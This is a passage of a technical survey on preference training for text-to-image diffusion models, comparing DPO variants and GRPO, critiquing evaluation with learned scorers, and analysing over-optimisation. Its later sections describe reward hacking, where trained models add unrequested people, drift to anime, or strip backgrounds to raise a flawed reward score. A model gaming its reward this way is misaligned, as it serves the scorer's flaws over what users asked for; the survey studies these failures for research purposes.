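This is the same formula as the reward-based multiplier in PNAPO, apart from the factor γ and the rescaled scores. SmPO-Diffusion is therefore not strictly reward-free either, although the PickScore scores can be computed before training starts.

For similar preferences, the loss in Lu and colleagues' formula approaches −log 0.5, or 0.693, rather than zero as they write, and the gradient approaches zero. For pairs with a small but real gap, the effect changes during training. The table uses their β of 2,000 and shows the weight on each pair at the start of training and again once the policy's error on the winner has fallen by 0.001 relative to its error on the loser.

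| Gap | Multiplier | Weight at the start | Weight after separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 500 | 269 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 997 | 239 |
| 0.5 | 2.45 | 2,449 | 36 |
| 1.0 | 4.62 | 4,621 | 0.9 |

Clear pairs dominate the updates at first. Once the policy has separated clear and close pairs by the same margin, the close pairs have far more weight, because the larger β for clear pairs makes their updates fade sooner. With an ordinary soft label of 0.6, the loss would be lowest when the policy's modelled preference was 0.6. In SmPO-Diffusion, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and a small preference gap only slows the policy's learning.

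The soft label also comes from one scorer, PickScore, rather than from a count of people. When a user chose the picture with the lower PickScore, SmPO-Diffusion reverses the label, whether the choice was a mistake or a matter of taste. This could affect many pairs, because PickScore scored only 70.5% on the prediction test that outsiders often failed. Lu and colleagues regard PickScore's labels as a cleaned version of the data, which is fair if the disagreements are mistakes.

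In Lu and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, smoothing the labels accounted for about a quarter of the gain in PickScore over Diffusion-DPO and about 7% of the gain in HPSv2.1. Most of the improvement came from recovering the denoising path by inversion. They also warn that gender stereotypes in Pick-a-Pic can carry over into the trained model, and smoothing the labels does not prevent this.

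In *α-DPO*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) change the loss instead of the labels. They argue that existing DPO objectives amount to minimising the forward KL divergence, which heavily penalises a model for giving very low probability to anything that occurs in the data. If 10% of labels favour an odd choice, the model has to give that choice some probability. They replace the forward KL with the α-divergence, a family of alternatives that can limit the influence of such outliers and let the model concentrate on the dominant preference. They adjust α during training according to the observed preferences.

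Li and colleagues count both mislabelled pairs and individual preferences as noise. This is clearly right for mislabelled pairs, but treating the 30 people who like watercolours as noise teaches the policy to ignore them more thoroughly than ordinary DPO would. That may be acceptable for a model that has to give everyone the same kind of picture, but a more robust loss can't settle whose taste should count.

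Telling a slip from a taste for watercolours requires several choices from the same person, because only the taste should help predict what they choose next. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) groups the choices in Pick-a-Pic v1 by user. It takes the 631 users with the most pairs, sets aside 50 pairs from each, fits a personal reward to the rest, and tests whether that reward predicts the choices set aside. It also runs a smaller experiment on artificial users whose preferences follow a known weighted reward, using 100 pairs to estimate the weights and another 100 to check them.

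A personal reward can treat a minority taste as information, whereas SmPO-Diffusion may reverse it and α-DPO downplays it. However, this approach needs an explicit reward and long user histories. The 631 users are the most active ones and make up only about 14% of the 4,375 in the training data. When someone has made only five choices, it is still hard to tell a mistake from an unusual taste.

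## Measured gains in image generation and the comparison with reinforcement learning

Researchers measure how preference training affects generated images by asking people to compare them, scoring them with models trained to predict people's choices, or checking whether the images contain what the prompt describes.

Human comparison is the most direct test, but it is slow and expensive, so most published results rely on models trained to score images. PickScore was trained on the choices in Pick-a-Pic, HPSv2 and HPSv3 on the second and third Human Preference Datasets, and ImageReward on its own set of paid judgements. The LAION aesthetic predictor rates how a picture looks and ignores the prompt, whereas CLIP measures only how well the picture matches the prompt.

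Papers report either the average score or the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the trained model's picture scores higher than the original model's, however large or small the difference. The two can give very different impressions. In tests by Fu and colleagues, Diffusion-DPO raised the average PickScore of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by a seemingly negligible amount, from 0.2088 to 0.2131, but the trained model won on 76% of prompts.

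Prompt-following tests are stricter, and they measure whether a picture matches its prompt, not whether people would like it. GenEval uses short prompts about objects, and a detection program checks whether the picture has the right objects in the right number, colour and position. DPG-Bench uses longer, more detailed prompts.

### When the scorer and the model learn from the same choices

Many methods train on Pick-a-Pic and then report PickScore, which was trained on the same dataset. Testing on new prompts doesn't make the evaluation independent, because the policy and the scorer have both learned the same people's preferences. For example, both may have learned to favour the look of images made with strong classifier-free guidance. The score would then rise even if other people saw no improvement.

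The *Linear-DPO* results on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium show that the measured gain can depend heavily on the scorer. Li and colleagues trained the model on part of HPD v3 and compared it with the original on 2,532 prompts. HPSv3, which was also trained on HPD v3, rated the trained model higher on 78.4% of them. PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor rated it higher on 60% to 62%, and CLIP on 49.6%, which is no detectable change. The HPSv3 figure alone would therefore overstate the gain, though shared data may not explain the whole gap, since HPSv3 is also newer and might detect improvements that the older scorers miss.

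Li and colleagues chose β for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL using PickScore on Pick-a-Pic test prompts, and for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium using HPSv3 on HPD v2 test prompts. They reported final results with the same scorers on the same prompt sets, which favours their method over any baseline they did not tune in the same way.

### Results on shared base models

The table compares four recent methods by ImageReward, because ImageReward was not trained on data from Pick-a-Pic. It is still an automatic score, learned from judgements of older pictures. Earlier sections covered Linear-DPO, Diffusion-SDPO, and Kang and colleagues' combination of a moving reference and reweighted noise levels. The fourth method, Anisotropic Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization (APO, 2026), penalises denoising errors more heavily in directions where the reference model's noise estimate is most sensitive to changes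 in the noisy picture.

Signed numbers are changes in average score from the original model, and percentages are win rates against it. A dagger marks a baseline that the testers appear to have trained themselves instead of downloading. All results use HPD v2 test prompts except Kang and colleagues' SDXL results, which use Pick-a-Pic prompts.

| Base model | New method | SFT | Diffusion-DPO | New method's result |
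|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | Linear-DPO | +0.63 | +0.19 | +0.75 |
| SD 1.5 | Diffusion-SDPO | +0.71 | +0.22 (64%) | +0.67 (79%) |
| SD 1.5 | Kang and colleagues | 80%† | 68%† | 80% |
| SD 1.5 | APO | +0.34† | +0.17† | +0.52 (86%) |
| SDXL | Linear-DPO | −0.06 | +0.23 | +0.31 |
| SDXL | Diffusion-SDPO | −0.05 | +0.11 (59%) | +0.13 (58%) |
| SDXL | Kang and colleagues | – | 68% | 73% |
| SDXL | APO | – | – | 87% |
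| SD3-Medium | Linear-DPO | +0.01† | −0.01† | +0.06 (59%) |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred images beats plain Diffusion-DPO in all four papers, and two of the four new methods do no better than supervised fine-tuning. Kang and colleagues averaged win rates over five scorers. Their method reached 78.1% on HPD v2 prompts, compared with 77.7% for supervised fine-tuning. On the PartiPrompts collection, it reached 78.2%, compared with 72.3%.

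Stable Diffusion 1.5 can improve just by imitating the winning images, so a high score on this model is weak evidence that a method has learned from the comparisons. The test of implicit rewards on unseen pairs supports this. Supervised fine-tuning, Diffusion-KTO and DSPO each picked the image people preferred about 51% of the time, although their average win rates against the original model were above 74%.

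SDXL is a better test because supervised fine-tuning no longer helps. It lowered ImageReward in both papers that measured this, while every preference method raised it. However, the preference methods' gains are smaller than on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and barely extend to appearance. In tests by Kang and colleagues, the released Diffusion-DPO model scored higher than the original SDXL on the aesthetic predictor for 51% of prompts, as did their own method. Diffusion-SDPO reached 49% in tests by Fu and colleagues.

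The APO results on SDXL do not fit this pattern. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports an aesthetic win rate of 89% over the original SDXL on HPD v2 prompts. APO also beat the original model on PickScore in 90% of cases, but beat supervised fine-tuning in only 60%. The smaller margin suggests that supervised fine-tuning greatly improved SDXL in that paper, whereas Li and colleagues and Fu and colleagues found that it lowered PickScore. APO may well be better than its rivals, but its lead over the original SDXL needs an independent check.

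### Why scores from different papers don't mix

Even before preference training, Stable Diffusion 1.5 gets different scores in different papers. Its average ImageReward on HPD v2 prompts is 0.17 in the APO paper, 0.10 in *Linear-DPO* and −0.05 in *Diffusion-SDPO*. This spread of 0.22 is as large as the gain from Diffusion-DPO, so only gains measured within the same paper are comparable.

Reported gains also depend on who runs the test. In their Diffusion-SDPO paper, Fu and colleagues report that the method raised ImageReward on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 0.67. The APO paper reports a gain of 0.22 using the released Diffusion-SDPO weights, the same guidance weight and the same number of sampling steps.

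Scores from re-implementations can differ just as much. Fu and colleagues had no official code for DMPO, so they wrote their own version, which scored 0.32 on HPD v2 prompts. Li and colleagues instead copied the 0.64 reported in the original DMPO paper. The choice of figure determines whether DMPO looks like a weak baseline or a competitive one. The full results of Fu and colleagues also seem to contain a copying error, because Diffusion-KTO has identical values for four of its five scores on two different sets of prompts.

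Some reported differences are too small to interpret. With 400 prompts and one image per prompt, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Adding the safeguard from Diffusion-SDPO to DSPO gave an average win rate of 52% over DSPO alone, so this comparison doesn't establish an improvement.

### A human test

The APO paper also includes a human evaluation, while the other three compare models using automatic scores. Forty professional participants each judged 50 sets of pictures, shown in random order, from the original SDXL, a version trained with Diffusion-DPO and a version trained with APO. They rated fit to the prompt, realism, aesthetic quality and overall preference. APO came first on all four, and participants preferred it in 78% of comparisons on realism and 76% on aesthetic quality.

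These margins are large whether chance is 50%, as in a choice between two pictures, or 33%, as in a choice among three. They also avoid the circularity of learned scorers. But the evaluation covers only one base model and comes from the team that developed APO. It supports APO over plain Diffusion-DPO but provides little evidence of how APO compares with its closest rivals, Diffusion-SDPO and Linear-DPO, which it does not include.

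### Prompt-following on larger models

Fu and colleagues ran GenEval on FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model with 12 billion parameters. They trained it on 186,000 preference pairs collected in-house.

| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | DPG-Bench | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.66 | 85.75 | 0.99 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.23 | 58.97 | −0.78 |
| Diffusion-DPO, learning rate 100 times smaller | 0.66 | 85.78 | 0.99 |
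| Diffusion-DPO with the SDPO safeguard | 0.71 | 86.36 | 1.11 |

Plain Diffusion-DPO ruined the model at the higher learning rate and hardly changed it at the lower one. Fu and colleagues conclude that the method tends to do one or the other on large flow-matching models. Two learning rates a hundredfold apart are not enough to show this, because a rate between them might have worked.

It is also hard to tell what caused the gain with the safeguard. The chosen setting reduced the loser's weight to about 0.1, so training was close to supervised fine-tuning on the winners. The FLUX results include no supervised baseline, and high-quality winners with improved captions could have raised the GenEval score on their own.

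Preference training barely changed the GenEval score of Ovis-U1, a model that generates and edits images. The original model scored 0.89, the DPO version 0.88 and the safeguarded version 0.89. The safeguard did raise the DPG-Bench score from 83.7 to 84.8. A model that already follows simple prompts well has little room to improve on GenEval, and ordinary preference pairs rarely isolate a specific error such as a wrong number of objects.

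### Reinforcement learning with groups of pictures

Much of the recent work on reinforcement learning for image models uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from language models. For each prompt, the current policy generates a group of pictures and a reward function scores them. The advantage of a picture is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

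advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four pictures score 6, 7, 7 and 8, the mean is 7, the standard deviation is 0.71, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update makes the denoising steps that led to the best picture more probable and those that led to the worst less probable. The two average pictures have no effect. The group mean also replaces the separate network that some reinforcement learning methods need to estimate future reward.

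Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, brought this approach to image generation. Flow-matching models first need randomness added to each sampling step, as in the derivation of Linear-DPO. The APO paper describes online reinforcement learning as increasingly popular, and reports that some later methods cover images and video in a single framework while others aim to reduce computation.

Diffusion-DPO and GRPO both start from a pretrained model. Diffusion-DPO also needs stored preference pairs and a reference model, while GRPO needs prompts, a reward function that can score any picture the policy might produce, and enough computing power to keep generating pictures. Lu and colleagues write that online methods can achieve strong alignment but require substantial sampling and careful tuning to avoid instability.

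As a rough illustration, a GRPO run that generates 16 pictures per prompt with 20 denoising steps each would need 320 network evaluations per prompt, before any training on the results. Diffusion-DPO uses existing pictures and needs four evaluations for each pair in an update. Generating new pairs takes more evaluations, but only once. For PNAPO, Lu and colleagues needed 2 million evaluations to generate all their pictures. The GRPO run would reach that number after 6,250 prompts and would have to keep sampling until training ended.

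Total training time depends on the number of updates as well as how long each one takes. APO took 113 hours on an A100 processor for Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 206 for Diffusion-DPO, because it stopped after 900 updates instead of about 2,000, although each update was about a fifth slower. Fresh samples can shorten training in the same way. LPO, which applies the DPO loss to candidates generated during training, needed far fewer hours than Diffusion-DPO in its own paper. Reinforcement learning uses more computation per update, but this doesn't show that it needs more to reach a given quality.

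### The best case for each approach

Reinforcement learning is most attractive when a program can check the result. If the prompt asks for four apples, a detector can count them in every new picture without human labels or a preference model, so the reward stays meaningful as the policy improves. Stored preference pairs are a poor way to teach counting, because the preferred image may have been chosen for its lighting and may contain the wrong number of apples. A model trained with such a detector needs a different test afterwards, for the same reason that PickScore is a questionable metric for models trained on Pick-a-Pic.

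DPO is most attractive when the goal is to match people's taste and people have already compared suitable pictures. It can learn directly from their choices, without a separate reward model whose errors the policy could exploit. It also suits teams that lack the resources for continuous sampling, and Lu and colleagues designed PNAPO with such teams in mind. However, PNAPO labels its pairs with a reward model, so it gives up part of DPO's advantage. PNAPO differs from online reinforcement learning mainly in that it generates its pictures once, before training.

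The papers behind the results table do not show whether direct preference optimisation or reinforcement learning works better. Kang and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results, and Li and colleagues make a similar claim, but they mainly compare their methods with supervised fine-tuning and other preference losses, and neither includes Flow-GRPO. A fair comparison would use the same base model, prompts, reward model and processor hours for both approaches, and have people judge the images.

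Developers can also use both methods. They can train on stored pairs first, because this takes little compute, and then use online training to correct the faults that remain. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied Diffusion-DPO to base models that could already generate pictures, so Liu and colleagues overstate its role when they write that DPO forms the basis of such open models. The example still shows that DPO is in use beyond small research models.

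### Fresh samples and the choice of loss

A comparison between DPO and GRPO changes both the loss and the images it is applied to, and the images may matter more. Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with three losses on three datasets. The table gives the average HPSv3 score on HPD v2 prompts, where the original model scored 12.18.

| Training data | SFT | Diffusion-DPO | Linear-DPO |
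|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | 11.35 | 11.59 | 11.84 |
| All of HPD v3 | 11.76 | 12.31 | 12.46 |
| Filtered HPD v3 | 11.99 | 13.27 | 13.62 |

The filtered set keeps 210,008 comparisons, less than a fifth of HPD v3. Its pictures are real images or come from strong recent models, including Stable Diffusion 3 Medium itself. Replacing Pick-a-Pic with this set raised the score of Diffusion-DPO by 1.68, whereas replacing Diffusion-DPO with Linear-DPO on the same data raised it by 0.35 at most. On Pick-a-Pic, all three losses left the model worse than before training. (Elsewhere in the paper, the best Diffusion-DPO score is 12.84 instead of 13.27. With that figure, the effect of the data is 1.25 and the largest effect of the loss 0.78.)

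HPSv3 was trained on HPD v3, which probably inflates the scores in the two lower rows relative to the first. This overlap doesn't easily explain why the filtered set did so much better than the full dataset, since the scorer's training data was the same in both cases. A more likely reason is that the filtered images are closer in quality to what the policy produces, so the policy can still learn from the differences within each pair.

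Images generated during training come from the current policy, so they reflect changes in it. If training introduces a new fault, such as oversaturated skies, new samples will contain it and a reward function can penalise it. A dataset collected earlier may contain no examples of that fault.

The APO paper offers some indirect evidence for this advantage. Its tests on SDXL include LPO, which keeps the DPO loss but draws new samples. Averaged over four scorers, APO beat plain Diffusion-DPO on 60% of HPD v2 prompts and Diffusion-SDPO on 58%, but it beat LPO on only 52%, and LPO was ahead on PickScore. LPO was also APO's closest competitor on PartiPrompts, but on Pick-a-Pic prompts the closest was InPO, an offline method that recovers denoising paths by inversion. Unlike the offline methods, LPO also uses a learned scorer and compares candidates at individual denoising steps. Its results therefore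 show that the DPO loss can compete when the samples are fresh, but not how much the fresh samples contribute.

DiffusionNFT, another online method from 2025, combines online sampling with the forward noising process that Diffusion-DPO uses, so it doesn't depend on the probabilities of the sampler's own steps. Researchers could measure directly what new samples contribute by training two copies of a model with this kind of loss, one on stored images and the other on newly generated ones, and using the same reward model to label both sets.

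## Over-optimisation toward visual preferences

In online training, a reward function can penalise a new fault only if the fault lowers the score. A fault that raises the score becomes more common as training continues. DPO has no separate reward model in its loss, and whether the same thing can happen with it depends partly on how over-optimisation is defined.

### The over-optimisation curve

*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, in which Liu and colleagues developed the noise-aware scorer, tracks two scores during training. Training tries to raise the proxy score, while the "golden" score plays no part in it. Over-optimisation is training past the golden score's peak. In the paper's runs, both scores rise at first, but later the golden score stalls or falls while the proxy score fluctuates or levels off.

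Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, report a run in which scores diverged. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo only to raise its CLIP score, passing the gradient of this explicit reward into the last two denoising steps. The table shows the change from the original model on CLIP and on three scorers not used in training. ICT mainly measures fit to the prompt, while HPS and HP measure human preference.

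| Training step | CLIP | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

The preference scores fell without first rising, so the run shows only the second half of the over-optimisation curve. ICT and CLIP scores both rose, so the decline may also reflect a real trade-off, in which the images matched their prompts better but looked worse.

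A held-out scorer is also fallible. Liu and colleagues use PickScore as the golden score, and pictures from late in a long training run may look unlike anything in PickScore's training data. A blind comparison by people who can see the prompt is more reliable. It also helps distinguish over-optimisation from a change in style. If people prefer the later pictures, a drift towards anime is an improvement, even if the pictures look very different from the original model's.

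Over-optimisation also differs from likelihood displacement, which concerns the probability of the winners in the training data, and the CLIP run had no winners or losers.

### Is DPO immune?

DPO is said to be immune to reward hacking because reward hacking exploits flaws in a reward model, and DPO has no reward model.

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new pictures and a scorer rates them. If one picture in a thousand scores well because of a flaw in the scorer, the update makes similar pictures more probable. Basic DPO never scores new pictures, so it cannot find such flaws by trial and error.

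But the flaw can already be in the labels. DPO uses no reward model at any stage, but it has the same optimum as RLHF, so the ideal DPO policy maximises the reward that best fits the labels, minus the KL penalty. Suppose the original model puts a person in 5% of its pictures for landscape prompts that don't mention people. Raters choose the picture with a person in 60% of otherwise equal pairs, perhaps because a figure catches the eye. The best-fitting reward is then log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher for a picture with a person. At the optimum, the odds of a person appearing rise by a factor of 1.5^(1/β). With β = 1, people appear in 7% of the landscapes, and with β = 0.1 they appear in 75%.

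The implicit reward is also fitted to a finite number of labels, often one per pair. When a pair has only one label, the observed preference rate for the winner is 100%, so the best-fitting reward gap is infinite. The loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of β. A network can't fit every pair separately because all pairs share its weights, but with enough training it can begin to fit chance patterns in the data.

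Many DPO pairs also get their labels from a scorer, as in PNAPO, and so carry its biases.

Experiments with language models provide evidence that this matters. Rafailov and colleagues reported the over-optimisation curve for DPO in 2024. More recently, Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, using stored pairs and no reward model in the loss. The table gives the trained models' win rates against the original model, as judged by GPT-4 on summaries of 512 posts. SquaredPO is Pipano and colleagues' method, which uses the (log t)²/2 penalty, and χPO is an earlier method that adds a different penalty to the usual one.

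| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

DPO went from a slight lead to losing about two thirds of comparisons. The fall is clear, but the initial lead is barely larger than the reported uncertainty of one point. SquaredPO avoided the fall but never clearly beat the original model. Likelihood displacement happened at the same time. Of the winning summaries that lost probability in the first pass under DPO, 99.6% lost more in each of the next three passes. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the fall in quality came from displacement and how much from fitting flaws in the data.

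Direct evidence of over-optimisation is more limited for Diffusion-DPO. In the long runs by Fu and colleagues, automatic preference scores followed the same curve, even though the loss contained no reward model. However, errors on both pictures were also rising, and the held-out evaluation used automatic scorers rather than people. The runs show that Diffusion-DPO models can be trained for too long, but not which flaw in the labels, if any, the training exploited.

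Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define reward hacking broadly enough to include DPO. They trace hacking to the compression of many human values into a single score, and count DPO among the methods that push a policy towards outputs where the score fails to reflect those values. Under a narrower definition, which requires the policy to exploit a scorer during training, offline DPO cannot reward-hack, though it can still over-optimise.

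### Faults that raise the score

The clearest visual cases come from training with an explicit reward. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a fast version of Flow-GRPO, using their own scorer as the reward. Each update used 32 prompts and groups of 18 pictures, so the model had generated roughly 450,000 pictures by step 780. By then it sometimes added people when the prompt hadn't mentioned any. It also drifted towards anime and illustration when the prompt didn't ask for a photograph or a realistic style.

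Liu and colleagues say the extra people appear because the scorer tends to rate pictures with people more highly. These people are stronger evidence of hacking than the anime style, because the prompt didn't ask for them, whereas some users might like the style. The paper gives example pictures of both faults but no rates, so it is unclear how common they were. In a much shorter ReFL run of 150 steps with the same scorer, the proxy score and PickScore rose together with no obvious hacking.

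A reward that a program can verify has a different weakness. The GenEval detector can reliably reward the right number of objects, but it ignores most of the rest of the picture. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) used GenEval as the only reward in a reinforcement learning run. The model learned to draw the right objects, but often with a simplified composition and little or no background. Liang and colleagues found this kind of reward hacking typically more severe than hacking of human-preference scorers, and say it can appear very early in training.

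A DPO loss doesn't prevent such problems if a scorer supplies the preference pairs. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with TailorPO-G, the variant of their method that also uses the reward model's gradient. They trained four versions on animal prompts, each with a different scorer, and tested every version with all four scorers. The table shows how much each average score changed from the original model's.

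| Scorer used in training | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | +1.17 | +0.39 | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| ImageReward | +0.22 | +0.61 | +0.50 | +0.01 |
| HPSv2 | −0.34 | +0.27 | +0.52 | −0.16 |
| PickScore | +0.15 | +0.18 | +0.20 | +0.48 |

Training with three of the scorers improved all four measures. Training with HPSv2 also raised ImageReward, but lowered the aesthetic score and PickScore. The table covers only the end of training, so it doesn't show whether those two scores had risen earlier.

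Wang and colleagues list many other visual faults from the literature, including oversaturated colours, grid patterns, duplicated objects and lopsided faces. Models rewarded for legible text have covered images with very large lettering. In 3D generation, a scorer given only 2D views can reward an object with several front faces. The survey gives no rates for these faults either.

Wang and colleagues also point to a weakness of GRPO, which divides rewards by the standard deviation of the group. Scores of 7.00, 7.01, 7.01 and 7.02 give the same advantages as the 6, 7, 7 and 8 in the earlier example. If the scorer can't reliably distinguish such similar pictures, GRPO trains on the scorer's errors as strongly as on real differences.

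The problem goes back to the first attempts to train diffusion models by reinforcement learning. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note that DDPO relied on early stopping and DPOK, another method from 2023, on a KL penalty. They found little statistical evidence at the time that either remedy reduced over-optimisation. They proposed measuring the problem by testing a model with scorers not used in its training, as Ren and colleagues later did.

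### Prompts with different score ceilings

Ba and colleagues suggest that hacking arises partly because some prompts have lower maximum scores than others. They generated 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of ICT scores varied from prompt to prompt. For example, the best faithful picture of a grey wall might score 6, while the best picture of a castle at sunset might score 9. Once the policy's pictures of the wall score 6, it can raise the score further only by departing from the prompt, such as by adding a person in front of the wall.

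Their explanation of how training causes this is less convincing. They blame a loss of the form

loss = C − weighted sum of the rewards

where C is a single target for every prompt. But C is a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient, and changing it would not change training. A more plausible explanation is that this loss always rewards a higher score, even when a prompt has reached its ceiling.

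Their method, Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport (PG-OT), therefore sets targets for each prompt. Before training, the original model generates 50 pictures per prompt, and several reward models score them. The targets are the scores of the pictures on the Pareto frontier, which are those that no other picture beats on one measure without scoring lower on another. During training, the loss moves the scores of weaker pictures towards the frontier. Optimal transport matches these pictures to targets so that the total distance between their scores is as small as possible.

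The experiments give only limited support to the idea that ceilings are the main problem. A simpler version, which gave each prompt its own target for each scorer and penalised the squared distance from it, beat the original model on both ICT and HP for 28% of prompts. Ordinary training on a weighted sum of four scorers achieved 26% to 30% without per-prompt targets. PG-OT reached 48%, but it also stopped using CLIP and HPS during training and continued with ICT and HP, the two scorers in this test.

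### Loss of variety

A policy can do well in comparisons of single images while generating nearly the same image every time. Win rates usually come from comparing one image per prompt, so they don't measure variety.

Without a KL penalty, a policy maximises expected reward by always producing the highest-scoring picture for each prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore describe loss of variety as a structural tendency of pure reward maximisation. The KL penalty prevents complete collapse, but a slight preference can still remove most of the variety. Suppose the original model draws a man in 60% of its pictures for the prompt "a doctor", and raters choose the man in 55% of otherwise equal pairs. The optimal policy then draws a man 92% of the time with β = 0.1 and 65% of the time with β = 1.

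The scorer is accurate in this example, because the raters did slightly prefer the pictures of men. But a choice between two pictures contains no information about how varied a whole set should be. A rater who prefers one picture of a male doctor to one picture of a female doctor may still dislike a model that generates only pictures of men. This limitation applies equally to DPO and to reinforcement learning with a reward model.

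The observed cases fit this account. Liang and colleagues found that models trained with human-preference rewards often collapse to the styles, colours and visual templates that the reward model favours. Wang and colleagues report blank images and motionless video clips as extreme cases. In a small experiment by Jiang and colleagues, Diffusion-DPO lost clusters even though its loss contains no reward model. That experiment used points in a plane, however, so it gives little indication of how much variety a large image model would lose.

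Training's effect on which people appear in the pictures is harder to judge. Liu and colleagues warn that optimisation can amplify biases in preference data and produce stereotyped pictures, and Lu and colleagues give a similar warning about gender in Pick-a-Pic. Neither warning includes an estimate of how much training narrows the range of people shown. Estimating this would require generating many pictures for each neutral prompt, such as "a doctor", before and after training, and separating the effect of training from biases the original model already had.

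### Which remedies work

Early stopping keeps the checkpoint saved before held-out scores began to fall. It doesn't correct the reward, but it works whatever caused the decline and applies to both DPO and reinforcement learning. In Pipano and colleagues' test, stopping DPO after one pass would have avoided the later declines, although the model had improved little by then.

It is hard to know when to stop optimising. Ba and colleagues automated this decision by having GPT-4o check pictures at intervals for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, the training program removes the responsible scorer and returns to an earlier version of the model. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases, and the checks added 0.4% overhead to training. Because the system compares pictures with known examples of collapse, it may miss faults that look different.

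KL penalties are less effective than their popularity suggests. Liang and colleagues found that a penalty slows the rise in reward, but models trained with and without it show similar reward hacking at similar rewards. They based this comparison on inspecting images and did not measure the similarity. Liu and colleagues also report that KL penalties and limits on update size delay hacking.

The landscape example shows why a penalty limits improvements as well as flaws. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the share of landscapes with people from 75% to 29%. If raters also chose sharper pictures in 60% of pairs, the same change would reduce the gain in sharpness by the same rule. The penalty is still useful when training time is limited, or when the early gains are mostly real and the flaws take longer to appear.

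Adding another reward can counteract a specific flaw. When Liang and colleagues combined GenEval with HPS, a human-preference scorer, the model kept the requested objects and drew fuller scenes. They report that this reduced and delayed reward hacking, but that shortcuts could still dominate after long training. Combining rewards can also lower individual scores. In a separate test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training with GenEval, HPS and CLIP together reached a GenEval score of 0.92, compared with 0.98 for GenEval alone, and an HPS score of 0.31, compared with 0.36 for HPS alone.

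Ba and colleagues' results illustrate that combining rewards doesn't guarantee pictures that people like better. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model scored higher than the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, and the percentage of human comparisons that PG-OT won against each model. All the methods used explicit rewards.

| Model | ICT | HP | CLIP | HPS | PG-OT preferred by people |
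|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | – | – | 76% |
| Trained on HP | 52% | 90% | 44% | 57% | 61% |
| Trained on HPS | 50% | 42% | 37% | 88% | 74% |
| Trained on all four, weighted 2:3:2:3 | 51% | 56% | 47% | 86% | 80% |
| Four separate adapters, merged equally | 51% | 54% | 42% | 82% | 74% |
| PG-OT | 56% | 85% | 44% | 62% | – |

Training on a weighted sum of all four scorers gave no sign of visible improvement, since PG-OT beat this model about as often as it beat the original. The model trained on HP alone came much closer to PG-OT, which suggests that one good scorer can be more useful than a mixture that includes poor ones. In Ba and colleagues' tests, HP predicted 88% of human choices, compared with 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP.

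These comparisons are indirect, and their samples may be small. Ba and colleagues describe ten annotators and 300 prompts, but every win rate they report equals a whole number divided by 93. If each win rate is based on 93 comparisons, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points.

Ba and colleagues may also have overstated PG-OT's lead in their main automatic result. They report that PG-OT beat the original on both ICT and HP for 48% of prompts, 11 percentage points more than the best rival, the model trained on HP, which they put at 36%. But that model won on ICT for 52.45% of prompts and on HP for 90.26%. If the figures cover the same pictures, it must have won on both for at least 42.7%, and PG-OT's lead would be about 5 points at most. PG-OT's 61% win rate over this model in the human test is better evidence that it helps.

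Another remedy is to reduce the effect of the training after it has finished. Many of these methods leave the original network unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. Multiplying the adapter by a number between 0 and 1 moves the model part of the way back towards the original, without further training. Merging several adapters has a similar result, because each contributes only part of its effect.

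The merged model in the table kept a high win rate on HPS, but it scored lower than the original on CLIP for more than half of the prompts, and PG-OT beat it about as often as it beat the original. It is also hard to explain why merging only the ICT and HP adapters gave an 83% win rate on HPS when the models trained separately on ICT and HP had reached only 49% and 57%. These results don't support merging as a reliable remedy, but they don't cover scaling back a single adapter.

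Jiang and colleagues' guidance method comes closer to such a test, although it blends two models' predictions instead of their parameters. Scores on SDXL peaked at a moderate guidance weight, so a user can search for the best setting with a held-out judge and lower the weight if the pictures look overdone. Like a KL penalty, a lower weight reduces wanted and unwanted changes together. It also doesn't reliably restore variety without losing some of the improvement.

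## Ranking one item above many in a recommender

Recommender researchers were training models to rank one item above many long before DPO, with a pairwise loss that looks almost the same.

### A pairwise loss older than DPO

Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, describe Bayesian Personalised Ranking (BPR), which they first presented in 2009. Each training example consists of a user u, an item i that the user has bought, clicked or watched, and an item j that they have not. BPR assumes that the user prefers i, although they may simply never have seen j, and minimises

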